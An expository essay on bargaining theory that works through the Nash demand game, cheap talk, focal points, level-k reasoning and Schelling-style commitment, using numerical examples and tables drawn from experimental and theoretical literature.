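# Talking before dividing: how pre-play communication affects incompatible demands

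## Division games, clashing demands and kinds of talk

In a division game, players must settle how to share a fixed amount or get a worse fallback. Examples include two firms splitting the profit from a joint project and a buyer and a seller haggling over a house. Economists often study the problem in its simplest form, the Nash demand game, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash. Two players each name a share at the same time. If the shares fit within the total, both players get what they named. Otherwise, both get whatever they would have had without a deal. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) wanted to model the negotiation process itself as a non-cooperative game, in which each player picks a move alone and nothing outside the rules enforces a bargain.

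Real bargainers usually talk before they settle. Game theorists use the term pre-play communication for messages that players exchange before making the choices that determine payoffs. Such messages might stop two people from together demanding more than there is to divide, but whether they do depends on why demands clash without communication and on what kind of messages the players can send.

### The game and its equilibria

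The total is M, the two demands are x1 and x2, and the disagreement payoffs (what each player receives if there is no agreement) are v1 and v2. When x1 + x2 ≤ M, player 1 receives x1, player 2 receives x2, and any remainder goes to nobody. When x1 + x2 > M, the demands are incompatible, and the players receive v1 and v2. We assume that both players know all of these numbers and that v1 + v2 is less than M, so a deal can leave both better off.

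A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Any two demands that add up to exactly M and give each player at least the fallback form an equilibrium. If player 1 asks for more, the demands clash and player 1 gets only v1, while asking for less just gives player 1 a smaller share. The same is true for player 2. With 100 to divide and fallbacks of zero, 50–50, 70–30 and 99–1 are all equilibria.

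Incompatible demands can also be an equilibrium. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, give the condition as x1 > M − v2 and x2 > M − v1. Each player then demands so much that the other could make the demands compatible only by accepting less than the fallback, so neither has a reason to back down. With fallbacks of zero, the standard case is both players demanding the whole 100.

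Even if we rule out the clashing equilibria because both players do badly in them, every exact division is still an equilibrium, so the players' demands can fail to match. Suppose player 1 has a 70–30 split in mind and player 2 has 50–50 in mind. Each demand is part of some equilibrium, but together they total 120, so both players get nothing. If player 1 had instead expected to get 30, the demands would have totaled 80, and 20 would have been wasted.

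### A worked example with 40 and 60

Suppose two players each demand either 40 or 60 out of 100, and both get zero if their demands total more than 100. Demanding 40 is safe because the total can't then exceed 100. Demanding 60 succeeds only if the other player demands 40. The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, 60–40 and 40–60, and both use up the full 100. But the players are in identical positions, so nothing in the game determines which of them should get the 60.

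If identical players behave identically, the only equilibrium left is a mixed one, in which each of them randomises. Let p be the probability that a player demands 60. Players will randomise only if both demands pay the same on average, so

40 = 60 × (1 − p), which gives p = 1/3.

| Demands | Probability | Total paid out | Left unclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | 80 | 20 |
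| 40 and 60, either way round | 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9 | 100 | 0 |
| 60 and 60 | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | 0 | clash |

On average, the pair collects 80 of the 100. Each player expects 40, the same amount a player would get by always letting the other have the bigger share. The average loss of 20 equals all the extra money the two were competing for.

The loss grows with the gap between the two demands. For any pair of demands a and 1 − a, written as fractions of the total with a below one half, the same indifference step gives the lower demand probability a/(1 − a). Connell and Rasmusen's *Splitting a Pie* finds the same probability for the lowest demand when players may mix over the whole interval from a to 1 − a. With demands of 20 and 80, each player would demand 80 75% of the time, the demands would clash 56% of the time, and the pair would collect only 40 of the 100 on average.

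Part of this comes from Nash's rule that unclaimed money disappears. Connell and Rasmusen prefer a rule under which players with compatible demands share the whole pie in proportion to those demands. Two players who both demand 40 then get 50 each, so a player gives up less by making a low demand. By their formula, players choosing between 40 and 60 would demand 60 only one time in five and clash one time in 25.

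Letting the players ask for 50 does not remove the bad equilibrium. Against an opponent who mixes 40 and 60 in the proportions above, a demand of 50 fits only when the opponent asks for 40, so it earns 33 on average, less than either of the other demands. Asking for 50 is a good idea only for a player who expects the other to ask for 50 or less.

### Strategic uncertainty and focal points

Both players in the example know all the rules and payoffs, but neither knows what the other will do. Economists call this strategic uncertainty. *The role of strategic uncertainty in games* (Feltovich and Swierzbinski, 2011) distinguishes a coordination type from a rationality type. Roughly, the coordination type is doubt about which sensible plan the other player has in mind, and the rationality type is doubt about whether the other player will act sensibly at all.

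Theorists have tried to narrow the many equilibria down to one. Anbarci and Feltovich point out that several standard methods agree when players are risk-neutral. Each player gets their fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks, so with M to divide and fallbacks of v1 and v2, player 1 gets x1 = ½(M + v1 − v2). If M is 100 and the fallbacks are 30 and 10, the split is 60–40. *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty in the Nash Demand Game* instead assumes that each player is slightly unsure of the other's demand, then shrinks that doubt to zero. If the doubt is symmetric, only the division Nash proposed survives. If it is not, the less uncertain player gets the bigger share. These are good reasons to take one division seriously, but they help actual players only if both reason that way.

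In practice, people seem to rely on a cruder method. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) asked an informal sample to write down claims on $100 under the rules above, and 36 out of 40 wrote $50. Schelling argued that each player picks an outcome that stands out because they expect the other to pick it too. Such an outcome is called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes this with a salience function, which scores each equilibrium by how much it stands out. The focal equilibrium is the one with the highest score. A unique focal point requires strong assumptions, including that the players share the same salience function.

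Fairness could explain the $50 claims just as well, so Schelling's variations are better evidence. In one, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to cover a $25 tax without talking. Most respondents divided it 10–15, in proportion to income, although the problem is logically the same as splitting $25. When Schelling added family sizes and spending habits to the question, most answers went back to an equal split. In another variation, a loser and a finder of $16 had heard a mediator suggest $11 and $5, and all 15 respondents claimed exactly those amounts. The samples were tiny and not properly controlled, but it is hard to see how a fixed taste for equality would produce this pattern.

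*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) reports that evolutionary models also favour equal splits. In a version of the game with demands of 3, 5 or 7 out of 10, they favour populations in which everyone demands 5 over the two unequal arrangements that also add up to 10. In Anbarci and Feltovich's experiment, however, the share of equal splits depended on the players' fallbacks. Equal splits made up 54% of agreements in the demand game when half the money beat both players' fallbacks, but 5% when one player's fallback was worth more than half, so that an equal split meant a loss for that player.

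### What a message can do

If player 1 says "I am taking 60" before the players make their demands, the effect depends on the rules governing the message.

Messages may be cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages. Whatever player 1 says, player 1 remains free to demand 40 or 75. The message can still matter because player 2 may respond to it, and that response affects what both players earn. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) concluded that such talk can produce partial but never complete coordination once interests conflict even slightly.

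A proposed 60–40 division may be an offer of a binding contract. If player 2 signs, the division takes effect and the demand stage no longer matters. Feltovich and Swierzbinski built their experiment around the difference between chat and binding contracts. One group could only chat before the demand game, while another could also propose and accept contracts.

Player 1's words may be a commitment, a step that penalizes player 1 for accepting less than 60 or makes accepting less impossible. For example, a union leader makes a commitment by publicly promising to resign over any raise below 6%. A commitment needs no consent from the other side, unlike a contract, and it changes the speaker's own payoffs, unlike cheap talk. If both players commit to 60, they can therefore be stuck with incompatible demands.

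Finally, they may be a numerical offer, such as 60 for me and 40 for you, which player 2 can accept on the spot. The number itself can also pull later offers and the final outcome toward it, an effect called anchoring, which requires neither a promise nor a penalty. Field evidence is therefore hard to interpret, because a high opening demand followed by a high settlement is consistent with anchoring, a credible commitment, or cheap talk that was believed. One can distinguish these explanations only by the rules of the exchange.

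Coordination also depends on who gets to speak. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) reviews experiments on the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. The 40/60 game has the same difficulty. Without messages, pairs coordinated 41% of the time. The rate rose to 55% when both players announced their intentions at once, and to 95% when only one player could speak. Two announcements can conflict, just as two demands can. One-way communication avoids this problem, but pairs almost always settled on the outcome the speaker preferred.

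Schelling had seen the same thing on a small scale. In one of his puzzles, two players won a prize only if they picked the same letter out of five. Each letter carried a different prize, and neither player knew the other's prizes. One player proposed R, the best letter for the proposer, and the organiser then cut off all further talk. Eight of the nine people who received the proposal wrote R.

Two-way talk sometimes works better than one-way talk, however. In the Stag Hunt, where both players prefer the same outcome but each finds it risky to aim for it alone, Crawford reports 90% success with two-way messages against 53% with one-way messages. Each player there needs reassurance from the other. Division games can probably create the same need when both players lean towards 50 but worry about the other's greed. When players are instead fighting over who gets 60, they need something to break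 the tie.

Experiments also differ in what players can say. Some give players a fixed menu of messages, often just the names of the available moves, and others let them write freely. With a menu of "40" and "60", a player can do little except claim an amount. Players who write freely can also suggest that both take 50, ask a question, argue about who deserves more, or make a threat. Free text is closer to ordinary bargaining, but if it changes the result, it is harder to tell which part of the conversation was responsible.

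### Measuring the outcome

Four measures cover most of what can happen.

- **Rate of incompatible demands:** the share of pairs with x1 + x2 > M. In the 40/60 example it is 1/9, or 11%.
- **Under-demanding:** demands that fit but leave part of the total unclaimed. One can count how often it happens (4/9 of the time in the example) or how much money it wastes (20 each time).
- **Efficiency:** the total the players receive as a share of the most they could have received, which is 80% in the example. Fallbacks count towards it, so a clash between players with fallbacks of 30 and 10 still scores 40%.
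- **Equality of the split:** the gap between the two payoffs, or the share of agreements that divide the money evenly.

Each of these measures can mislead when read alone. An efficiency of 80% could mean that every pair demanded 40 and 40, or that four pairs in five divided all the money and the fifth clashed. Talk that turned the first situation into the second would create clashes without changing efficiency. Equality can mislead too, because a 40–40 split is perfectly equal but leaves a fifth of the money unclaimed.

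### Fitting demands and accepting offers

Many bargaining experiments do not use simultaneous demands. In unstructured bargaining, the parties make and accept offers freely until a deadline, and the game ends in impasse if nobody has accepted an offer by then. Some theorists have argued that the demand game captures what is important in this richer setting. Anbarci and Feltovich compared the two with 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen. Pairs had £10 to divide, and each person had earned a fallback beforehand by encoding words into numbers. Half the participants made a single simultaneous demand. The others had two minutes to send proposals and could send no other messages.

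Pairs reached agreement 62% of the time in the demand game and 80% of the time with offers. When pairs agreed in the demand game, their average demands added up to only about 95% of the money, while accepted offers used practically all of it. People also took more advantage of a strong fallback when they could bargain by offers. In theory, the effects of one's own fallback and the opponent's fallback on one's demand should have a combined size of 1. Where an equal split was acceptable to both sides, the estimate was 0.27 in the demand game and 0.67 with offers.

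This is because a person who accepts an offer has seen the number and knows that the deal fits, whereas a person who names a demand has to guess the other's number. Offers also give a pair more than one try, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the other's number. Before simultaneous demands, a message may be the only clue a player gets about the other's number, while in unstructured bargaining the offers already provide such clues. A result about talk in one setting therefore need not carry over to the other.

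## What theory predicts when talk is free

The standard model of cheap talk between players who both want the bigger share comes from Farrell's 1987 paper. In the model, two firms decide whether to enter a market with room for only one. Each firm wants to be the one that enters, but both lose money if both enter. Before deciding, they make simultaneous, non-binding announcements of what they intend to do.

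In the model, as Crawford explains in the survey of cheap-talk experiments, players carry out the first pair of announcements that would be an equilibrium of the underlying game and ignore every other pair. If the talking ends without such a pair, they play the mixed equilibrium, as they would without talk. The model also assumes that the two players behave identically, because nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Talk can therefore help only if the players, who randomise over what to announce, happen to announce different things, which gives them different roles.

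### When the demands must match exactly

In a variant of the 40/60 game, the players earn money only if their demands total exactly 100. Two demands of 40 now earn nothing, just like two demands of 60.

Suppose the players cannot talk, and let p be the probability that each demands 60. Demanding 60 earns 60(1 − p) on average and demanding 40 earns 40p, so players are willing to randomise when p = 3/5. Each then expects 24. The pair fails whenever both make the same demand, which happens 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time.

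With one round of announcements added, each player announces 60 with probability q. If the announcements differ, the players carry them out. If they are the same, the players play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 24 to each.

Announcing 60 earns 60(1 − q) + 24q.

Announcing 40 earns 40q + 24(1 − q).

These are equal when 36 = 52q, so q = 9/13, or about 69%. The two announcements match 57% of the time, and when they do, the players fail 52% of the time, so the overall failure rate is about 30%. Each player expects 35 instead of 24.

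Some players announce 40 because conceding to a player who has announced 60 is worth 40, while a stand-off is worth only 24.

### When a demand of 40 always pays

In the ordinary 40/60 demand game, a player who demands 40 gets 40 whatever the other does. Each player therefore expects 40 in the mixed equilibrium, where both players demand 60 in 11% of pairs. The same calculation now gives a different result.

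Announcing 60 earns 60(1 − q) + 40q = 60 − 20q.

Announcing 40 earns 40q + 40(1 − q) = 40.

Announcing 60 is better for every q below 1, so in the only symmetric equilibrium both players always announce 60. Because these announcements clash, the players then act as if nobody had spoken. The clash rate stays at 11%, and the pair still collects 80 of the 100 on average. More rounds of talk don't help, because a stand-off is still worth 40 to each player after every round.

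A concession no longer has value, because a player who gives way in the talk stage secures only the 40 they could have had anyway by demanding it. In Farrell's market, a concession has value because a firm that stays out is assumed to do better when its rival enters than when nobody does. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, a short commentary on Farrell's paper, calls this assumption crucial and special, since one would ordinarily expect a firm that stays out to earn the same in both cases.

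The demand game is an example of that ordinary case. If we subtract 40 from every payoff, a player earns zero by giving way, gains 20 by taking 60 unopposed, and loses 40 in a clash. Rasmusen gives the probability of entry in the mixed equilibrium as G/(B + L + G), where G is the gain from entering alone, L the loss from a collision and B the benefit of staying out while the other enters. Here G is 20, L is 40 and B is zero, so the probability of demanding 60 is 20/60 = 1/3, as before. In the exact-match variant, G is 60, L is zero and B is 40, so the probability is 3/5.

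Farrell suggested that the analysis would also apply to bargaining in which both sides know the stakes, but it does so only if the payoffs are like those of the exact-match variant. Letting players with low demands share the leftover money, as Connell and Rasmusen propose, does not make talk more effective either, because each player then gets 48 from a stand-off, more than they would get by conceding.

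### Adding an equal split

Suppose players can also announce and demand 50. If both announce 50, they carry out their announcements, because two demands of 50 form an equilibrium. Demands of 50 and 60 are incompatible. Demands of 50 and 40 leave 10 unclaimed, so they are not an equilibrium, because either player could ask for more. Under Farrell's rule, players who announce either of these pairs ignore the announcements and play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 40 to each.

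Announcing 40 never earns more than 40. Announcing 60 earns more than 40 only if the other player announces 40, and nobody has a reason to announce 40. Announcing 50 earns 50 if the other player does the same, and 40 otherwise. If both announce 50, their demands don't clash and they collect the full 100 between them. A player who switches from 50 to any other announcement then drops from 50 to 40.

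Both players announcing 60 is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because either player could switch to 50 without losing anything and would gain if the other did the same.

The players could split the money equally without talking, but talk makes trying to do so less risky. Demanding 50 is a poor bet against someone who is mixing 40 and 60. A player who announces 50 and hears 60 loses nothing, because they still enter the demand stage expecting 40. Two identical players can also both announce 50 and then make compatible demands, so they don't need luck to give them different roles.

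This assumes that a failed exchange of messages doesn't affect what the players do next. If a player who announced 60 took the other's "50" as a sign of weakness and kept demanding 60, offering an equal split would put the player who offered it at a disadvantage.

### Which announcements are credible

Farrell's rule assumes that players believe announcements that fit together. Farrell and Rabin offer two tests of whether they should. A message is self-committing if the speaker's best move, once the listener believes it, is to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. In their example, someone who wants to eat with a friend names a restaurant. The message passes both tests because the speaker would eat alone if the two went to different restaurants.

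In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that a message can be self-committing and still be uninformative. Two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing because, if the partner believes it and hunts stag, the sender does best by hunting stag too. But a hunter who has already settled on rabbits would also like the partner to hunt stag, because the hunter then gets 8 instead of 7. Hunters would therefore send the same message whatever they planned to do, and Aumann concluded that it conveys no information.

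Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talk would help the hunters anyway. Farrell had also suggested in 1988 that the order of events might matter. Aumann's criticism is compelling if speakers choose their action before their message, but less clearly so if they choose the message first.

In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, Charness (1998) tested both orders with 162 participants in Barcelona. One player in each pair could send a written message, and the payoffs followed the structure of Aumann's example. In the riskiest version, choosing stag made sense only for a player at least 7/8 sure that the partner would choose it too. Without messages, players chose stag 35% of the time. When senders wrote their message before choosing an action, receivers followed a stag message 94% of the time (297 of 315 cases). When senders had to choose their action first, players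 chose stag only 52% of the time after such a message. Results in that condition varied widely between groups and did not differ significantly from those without messages.

Charness tested written promises in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, but 90% of all choices were defections, so promises did not simply make people cooperative. Aumann's argument therefore seems too strong as a prediction of how people behave, although the order effect suggests that listeners think about what a speaker has to gain.

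In division games, unlike the stag hunt, each player wants the other to ask for less. The table gives the speaker's payoff when the listener believes the message and responds best, by demanding 50 after "50" and 40 after "60".

| What the speaker really plans to demand | Payoff if the listener believes "50" | Payoff if the listener believes "60" |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 |

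A speaker who plans to demand 60 loses everything if the listener believes a promise of 50, because the listener then demands 50 too and the two demands are incompatible. A speaker who plans to demand 40 neither gains nor loses by promising 50. The listener therefore has good reason to trust a modest promise, and Aumann's objection does not apply here.

Neither player loses when the listener believes a claim of 60 and demands 40. But a speaker who secretly plans to demand 50 would also want the listener to believe the claim, because 50 is safe if the listener demands only 40. The listener can therefore reasonably think that the speaker would have claimed 60 even while planning to demand 50. But if the speaker meant the claim, a listener who dismisses it and demands 50 will cause a clash.

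Credibility is also not enough when both players talk. In the exact-match variant, a claim of 60 passes both tests, because a player who planned to demand 40 would get nothing if the claim led the other to demand 40 too. Farrell and Rabin point out that two such claims still cancel each other, and compare the result to two people on a sidewalk who keep stepping to the same side.

### Ignored messages and longer conversations

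The payoffs don't force anyone to listen. If player 2 will demand the same amount whatever player 1 says, player 1 may as well talk at random, and player 2 is then right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, conclude that adding talk does not by itself select an equilibrium. Players who were unsure how the other would play the game are now just as unsure how the other will use the conversation. In a demand game with no limits on demands and fallbacks of zero, both players can still demand the whole 100 after any amount of friendly talk.

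Farrell and Rabin find babbling implausible among people who share a language. They argue that a listener starts from a message's literal meaning and then asks why the speaker would want anyone to believe it. In Jamison's model, players can send as many messages as they like. With minimal assumptions about which messages are credible, meaningful communication leads to a Nash equilibrium, and to an efficient one if the players also choose their messages optimally.

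Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, concludes that if players talk for long enough and behave as equilibrium requires, each gets at least what they would get in the efficient equilibrium that is worst for them. Farrell and Rabin explain this minimum by noting that a player can always give up and say "You choose." Rabin rejects the strong claims that talk always produces an equilibrium, or always an efficient one.

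In the exact-match variant, for example, each extra round of announcements raises the value of a stand-off because the players will get another chance to agree. Repeating the earlier calculation with this higher value gives the following results.

| Rounds of announcements | Chance of announcing 60 in the first round | Failure rate | Each player expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 52% | 24.0 |
| 1 | 69% | 30% | 35.1 |
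| 2 | 84% | 22% | 39.2 |
| 3 | 96% | 20% | 40.0 |

Extra rounds of talk help, but they also make players more stubborn at the start, since they lose less by holding out when there is time left to talk. As rounds are added, each player's expected payoff approaches 40, which is exactly Rabin's floor, and the failure rate never falls below 20%. Even with unlimited talk, the pair therefore gets 80 of the 100 on average, the same as players of the ordinary 40/60 demand game get without talking.

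Rabin's floor is much less useful when players can name any split. Every exact division that gives both players at least their fallbacks is then an efficient equilibrium. Player 1's worst one gives just v1, so the result guarantees player 1 only what walking away would have provided. Long talk protects a player much better when custom or the rules have already narrowed the possible splits.

### Players who think only a few steps ahead

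Farrell's model assumes that the players' beliefs and plans already fit together in equilibrium. Level-k models drop this assumption. A level-0 player picks an action at random and announces it truthfully. A level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on. Studies that estimate these levels mostly find people at levels 1 to 3, and level 0 exists mainly in other players' beliefs. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, add a slight preference for honesty, so players tell the truth when lying would gain them nothing.

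Level-k reasoning offers an answer to Aumann. A level-1 listener believes the stag message. A level-2 speaker expects this, so the speaker sends the message and then hunts stag. Ellingsen and Östling argue that people pay attention to messages because they doubt that the other player is fully rational, a doubt that standard theory rules out.

Their main results cover games without tied payoffs, but the same reasoning works in the 40/60 demand game. Without talk, a level-1 player demands 40, because against random play, demanding 40 earns 40 and demanding 60 earns 30 on average. A level-2 player therefore demands 60, and a level-3 player demands 40.

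When both players announce at once, the levels behave as follows:

- Level 1 trusts the other's announcement and responds to it, demanding 40 after "60" and 60 after "40". Not knowing in advance what it will do, it announces either number at random.
- Level 2 expects the other player to respond in this way, so it announces 60 and demands 60 whatever it hears.
- Level 3 expects to meet that stubbornness, so it announces 40 and demands 40.

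If a third of the players are at each level and they meet at random, the results are:

| Who announces | Incompatible demands | Under-demanding | Exactly 100 claimed | Average total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11% | 44% | 44% | 80 |
| Both players | 14% | 14% | 72% | 83 |
| One player | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 |

Two-way talk raises efficiency slightly but also causes more clashes. The extra clashes come from pairs of level-1 players who both announce 40, believe each other, and then demand 60. Pairs of level-2 players clash every time, as they would without talk. One-way talk avoids both kinds of clash because the listener adapts to the speaker, although the speaker usually gets the 60.

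The equal thirds are only an illustration, and the predictions also depend on how players interpret an unexpected message. Crawford (2017) applied level-k thinking to longer conversations in the Battle of the Sexes in *Let's talk it over*. Like Farrell, Crawford finds that longer conversations help, but coordination can be better than Farrell's or Rabin's analysis implies. Crawford's model differs from Ellingsen and Östling's at level 4, where a player expects to hear a level-3 player's modest announcement. If the level-4 player hears a high claim instead, in Ellingsen and Östling's model they conclude that it comes from a level-2 player and give way. In Crawford's model, they treat the claim as a level-3 player's slip and hold firm, which leads to a clash if the other player also holds firm.

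The equal split is a bigger problem for level-k models of division games. If level-0 players choose at random among 40, 50 and 60, level 1 still demands 40 and level 2 still demands 60. Nobody above level 0 demands 50 without talk, and with talk only level-1 players propose it, by chance. Yet nearly everyone in Schelling's sample claimed half. A level-k model of division probably needs to start from the split people find obvious instead of random choice, but then most of its predictions would come from that starting point.

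There is also evidence that the model does not fully explain how speakers behave. In *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström tested one-way messages in eight games that people played only once. Players used messages both to coordinate and to deceive. Nash equilibrium and a close relative of level-k thinking together explained many of the patterns, but the behaviour of sophisticated senders was particularly hard to explain this way.

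### Which equilibrium will players choose?

These models still don't determine which division the players will reach. *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty in the Nash Demand Game* narrows the possible divisions by assuming each player is slightly unsure of the other's demand.

The reasoning is simplest when players care only about their average earnings. By asking for a little more, player 1 gains the extra amount if the demands still fit and loses x1 − v1, the demand minus the fallback, if they don't. When both players are equally unsure, a small increase is equally likely to cause a clash for either of them. Both are then content with their demands only if they have the same amount to lose, so x1 − v1 = x2 − v2. With equal fallbacks, this is an equal split. A player who is surer of the other's demand risks less by asking for more and so gets the bigger share.

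Applied directly to one-way talk, this last result gives the wrong prediction. A listener who believes an announcement knows more about the speaker's demand than the speaker knows about the listener's, so the listener should do better. But in the level-k model and in the Battle of the Sexes experiments, the speaker usually does better. The robustness model cannot capture the effect of speaking first because it has no stage in which one player hears a claim and backs down.

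These models don't capture ordinary conversation very well either. Their players choose from a short list of announcements, while real bargainers explain themselves, ask questions and appeal to fairness. Crawford (2017) argues in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication* that free conversation appears far more effective than a fixed menu of messages, but no existing model can represent the difference. Under Farrell's rule, talk had no effect in the 40/60 game until the players could say "50", so what they can say may matter as much as whether they can talk. Even then, one equilibrium had both players announcing 50 and another had both announcing 60. Whether people or language models open with 50 or 60 depends on what they expect from each other, and the theory takes those expectations as given.

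## What theory predicts when a stated demand is costly to withdraw

Two players who have both announced 60 can still choose their demands afresh if backing down has no consequences, but not if they would lose their jobs for accepting less than 60. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain by becoming unable to back down in this way.

In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000, and the seller knows this. The buyer can say "I won't go above $16,000", but the seller has little reason to believe it, because any price below $20,000 leaves the buyer better off than no deal. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 by paying more than $16,000. At $17,000, the buyer would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, and so would walk away. A seller who prefers $16,000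 to no sale should therefore accept $16,000.

The seller can try to undo the bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer and threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party collects nothing. The penalty therefore works best when the seller can't easily reach the person who would collect it.

### From a remark to a commitment

Suppose both players in the 40/60 game have demanded 60, and each can either hold firm or accept the 40 that the other has left. A player who expects the other to hold firm gets nothing by holding, and 40 minus any penalty by backing down. If the penalty is zero, "I am taking 60" was cheap talk. If it is more than 40, the player will hold. A penalty of 30 is a partial commitment. Backing down still leaves the player with 10, which is better than nothing, so an opponent who knows this can hold firm and expect the player to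 back down.

When the penalty for withdrawing a demand comes from people who are watching, political scientists call it an audience cost. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, gives the example of elected leaders whose voters punish them for retreating from a public demand. In talks with the United States in the 1980s, Canada publicly claimed sovereignty over the waters of its Arctic archipelago. The Canadian public then saw the issue as a challenge to the country's sovereignty, which left the negotiators little room to compromise until a later round sidestepped the question.

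Reputation works in a similar way. A union that bargains with many employers loses more by retreating than an employer that deals with only one union. But this commits the union only if the other employers can see both its opening demand and the final settlement, so secrecy removes the commitment. Schelling suggests that two sides who both fear a stalemate may therefore agree to keep their talks secret.

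Instructions alone can commit an agent. If a company's directors authorise an agent to pay up to $16,000 and can't meet again for months, the agent has no power to offer more.

In each case the other side must also know about the commitment. A seller who doesn't know about the buyer's bet has no reason to lower the price, and the bet still stops the buyer from raising the offer.

Schelling imagines a society in which some people treat the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, and everyone knows who they are. When one of them says "$16,000, cross my heart", the offer is final, whereas anyone else who says it is only bargaining, because what happens to the speaker afterwards is different.

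### When both sides commit

If everyone in this society could bind themselves, the first person to speak would win. Schelling then has the two sides bargain by letter, with each commitment binding as soon as its author signs it. If the letters cross in the post, both sides are bound to incompatible demands and there is no sale.

When both players state a demand of 60, binding commitments do more damage than cheap talk. Commitments make a clash certain, while cheap talk leaves the risk at 11%. Once committed, both players would like to undo the commitments, but they disagree about who should back down.

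Schelling expected the fear of such a stalemate to deter some people from committing. But a person can also gain by being unreachable, because the other side's letter can't deter someone known to be unable to receive it.

### Crawford's two-stage game

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, turned Schelling's argument into a formal game:

1. Both players announce demands at the same time, knowing only how likely it is that backing down will be costly.
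2. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns their own cost of backing down.
3. Each player then holds or concedes, again at the same time. If one holds and the other concedes, the one who holds gets their demand and the other gets the rest, minus the cost. If both hold, the game ends in impasse.

In the simplest version, backing down costs more than the whole pie with probability q and nothing otherwise. A player with the high cost never backs down. Crawford fixed in advance what players get if both concede. *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) instead gives each player what the other offered plus half of anything left over, which makes the game easier to analyze.

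Suppose q is 1/4, and both players plan to demand 50 out of 100. Player 1 considers asking for 60 instead. Each player will then concede unless they are stuck with their demand.

| Who is stuck | Probability | Player 1 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 9/16 | 55 |
| Only player 1 | 3/16 | 60 |
| Only player 2 | 3/16 | 50 |
| Both players | 1/16 | 0 |

Player 1 gets 51.6 on average by asking for 60, which is more than the safe 50. Player 2 can reason the same way, so the equal split is not an equilibrium. Dutta shows that whenever q is below 1/2, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse.

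Agreement is easier to sustain when commitments are more likely to bind. If q is 0.9, a player who asks for more than 50 faces an 81% chance that both players are stuck with their demands, and this risk discourages asking for more. Crawford found that equilibria without any impasse typically exist when q is high.

In Dutta's version, for every q between 0 and 1 there is also an equilibrium in which each player demands a share of (1 + q)/2. If q is 0.5, both demand 75, reach an impasse a quarter of the time, and get 37.5 each on average. Either player could avoid the risk of an impasse by asking for 25, but would then get only 25.

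### Commitment attempts that sometimes fail

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reached a harsher result. In their model, each player either stays flexible or pays a cost c to attempt a commitment. An attempt succeeds with probability q, whatever the player demands. If q is below 1 and c is low enough, both players try to commit to the entire pie. The two attempts succeed or fail independently, so conflict occurs with probability q².

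The result follows from iterated strict dominance, which means repeatedly removing any choice that does worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. The argument is simplest when attempts to commit always succeed and two flexible players split the money 50–50. Committing to 50 or less wastes c, since a flexible player gets at least as much without paying it. The remaining commitments are all above 50, so any two of them are incompatible.

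A player could commit to 80, or commit to 100 four times out of five and stay flexible otherwise. Against a flexible opponent, the first plan earns 80 and the second earns 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90, before costs. Against a committed opponent, committing earns nothing under either plan, but the second plan incurs the cost c less often. Committing to 80 is therefore never the best choice, and by the same argument, neither is committing to any other amount below 100.

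The table shows what happens when both players attempt to commit to 100 and attempts can fail. It leaves out the cost c and assumes that the players split equally if both attempts fail.

| | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed and nobody gets anything | 25% | 81% |
| One succeeds and takes 100 | 50% | 18% |
| Both fail and each gets 50 | 25% | 1% |
| Average total paid out | 75 | 19 |
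| Each player's average | 37.5 | 9.5 |
| Average for a player who stays flexible while the other attempts | 25 | 5 |

When both players attempt to commit, they lose a quarter of the surplus if q is 0.5 and about four fifths if q is 0.9. Both would do better if neither tried, but each does better by trying whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Against a flexible opponent, an attempt earns 75 or 95 instead of 50, and the last two rows show that it also earns more against an opponent who attempts to commit.

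If attempts to commit never fail, making one against someone who is certain to commit costs c and wins nothing. Two of the three outcomes that survive are therefore peaceful, but one player takes everything. In the third, conflict is very likely. If c is 1, for example, each player attempts to commit 98% of the time and they clash 96% of the time. A small chance of failure removes the two peaceful outcomes, because the player who would have given in now has some chance of winning.

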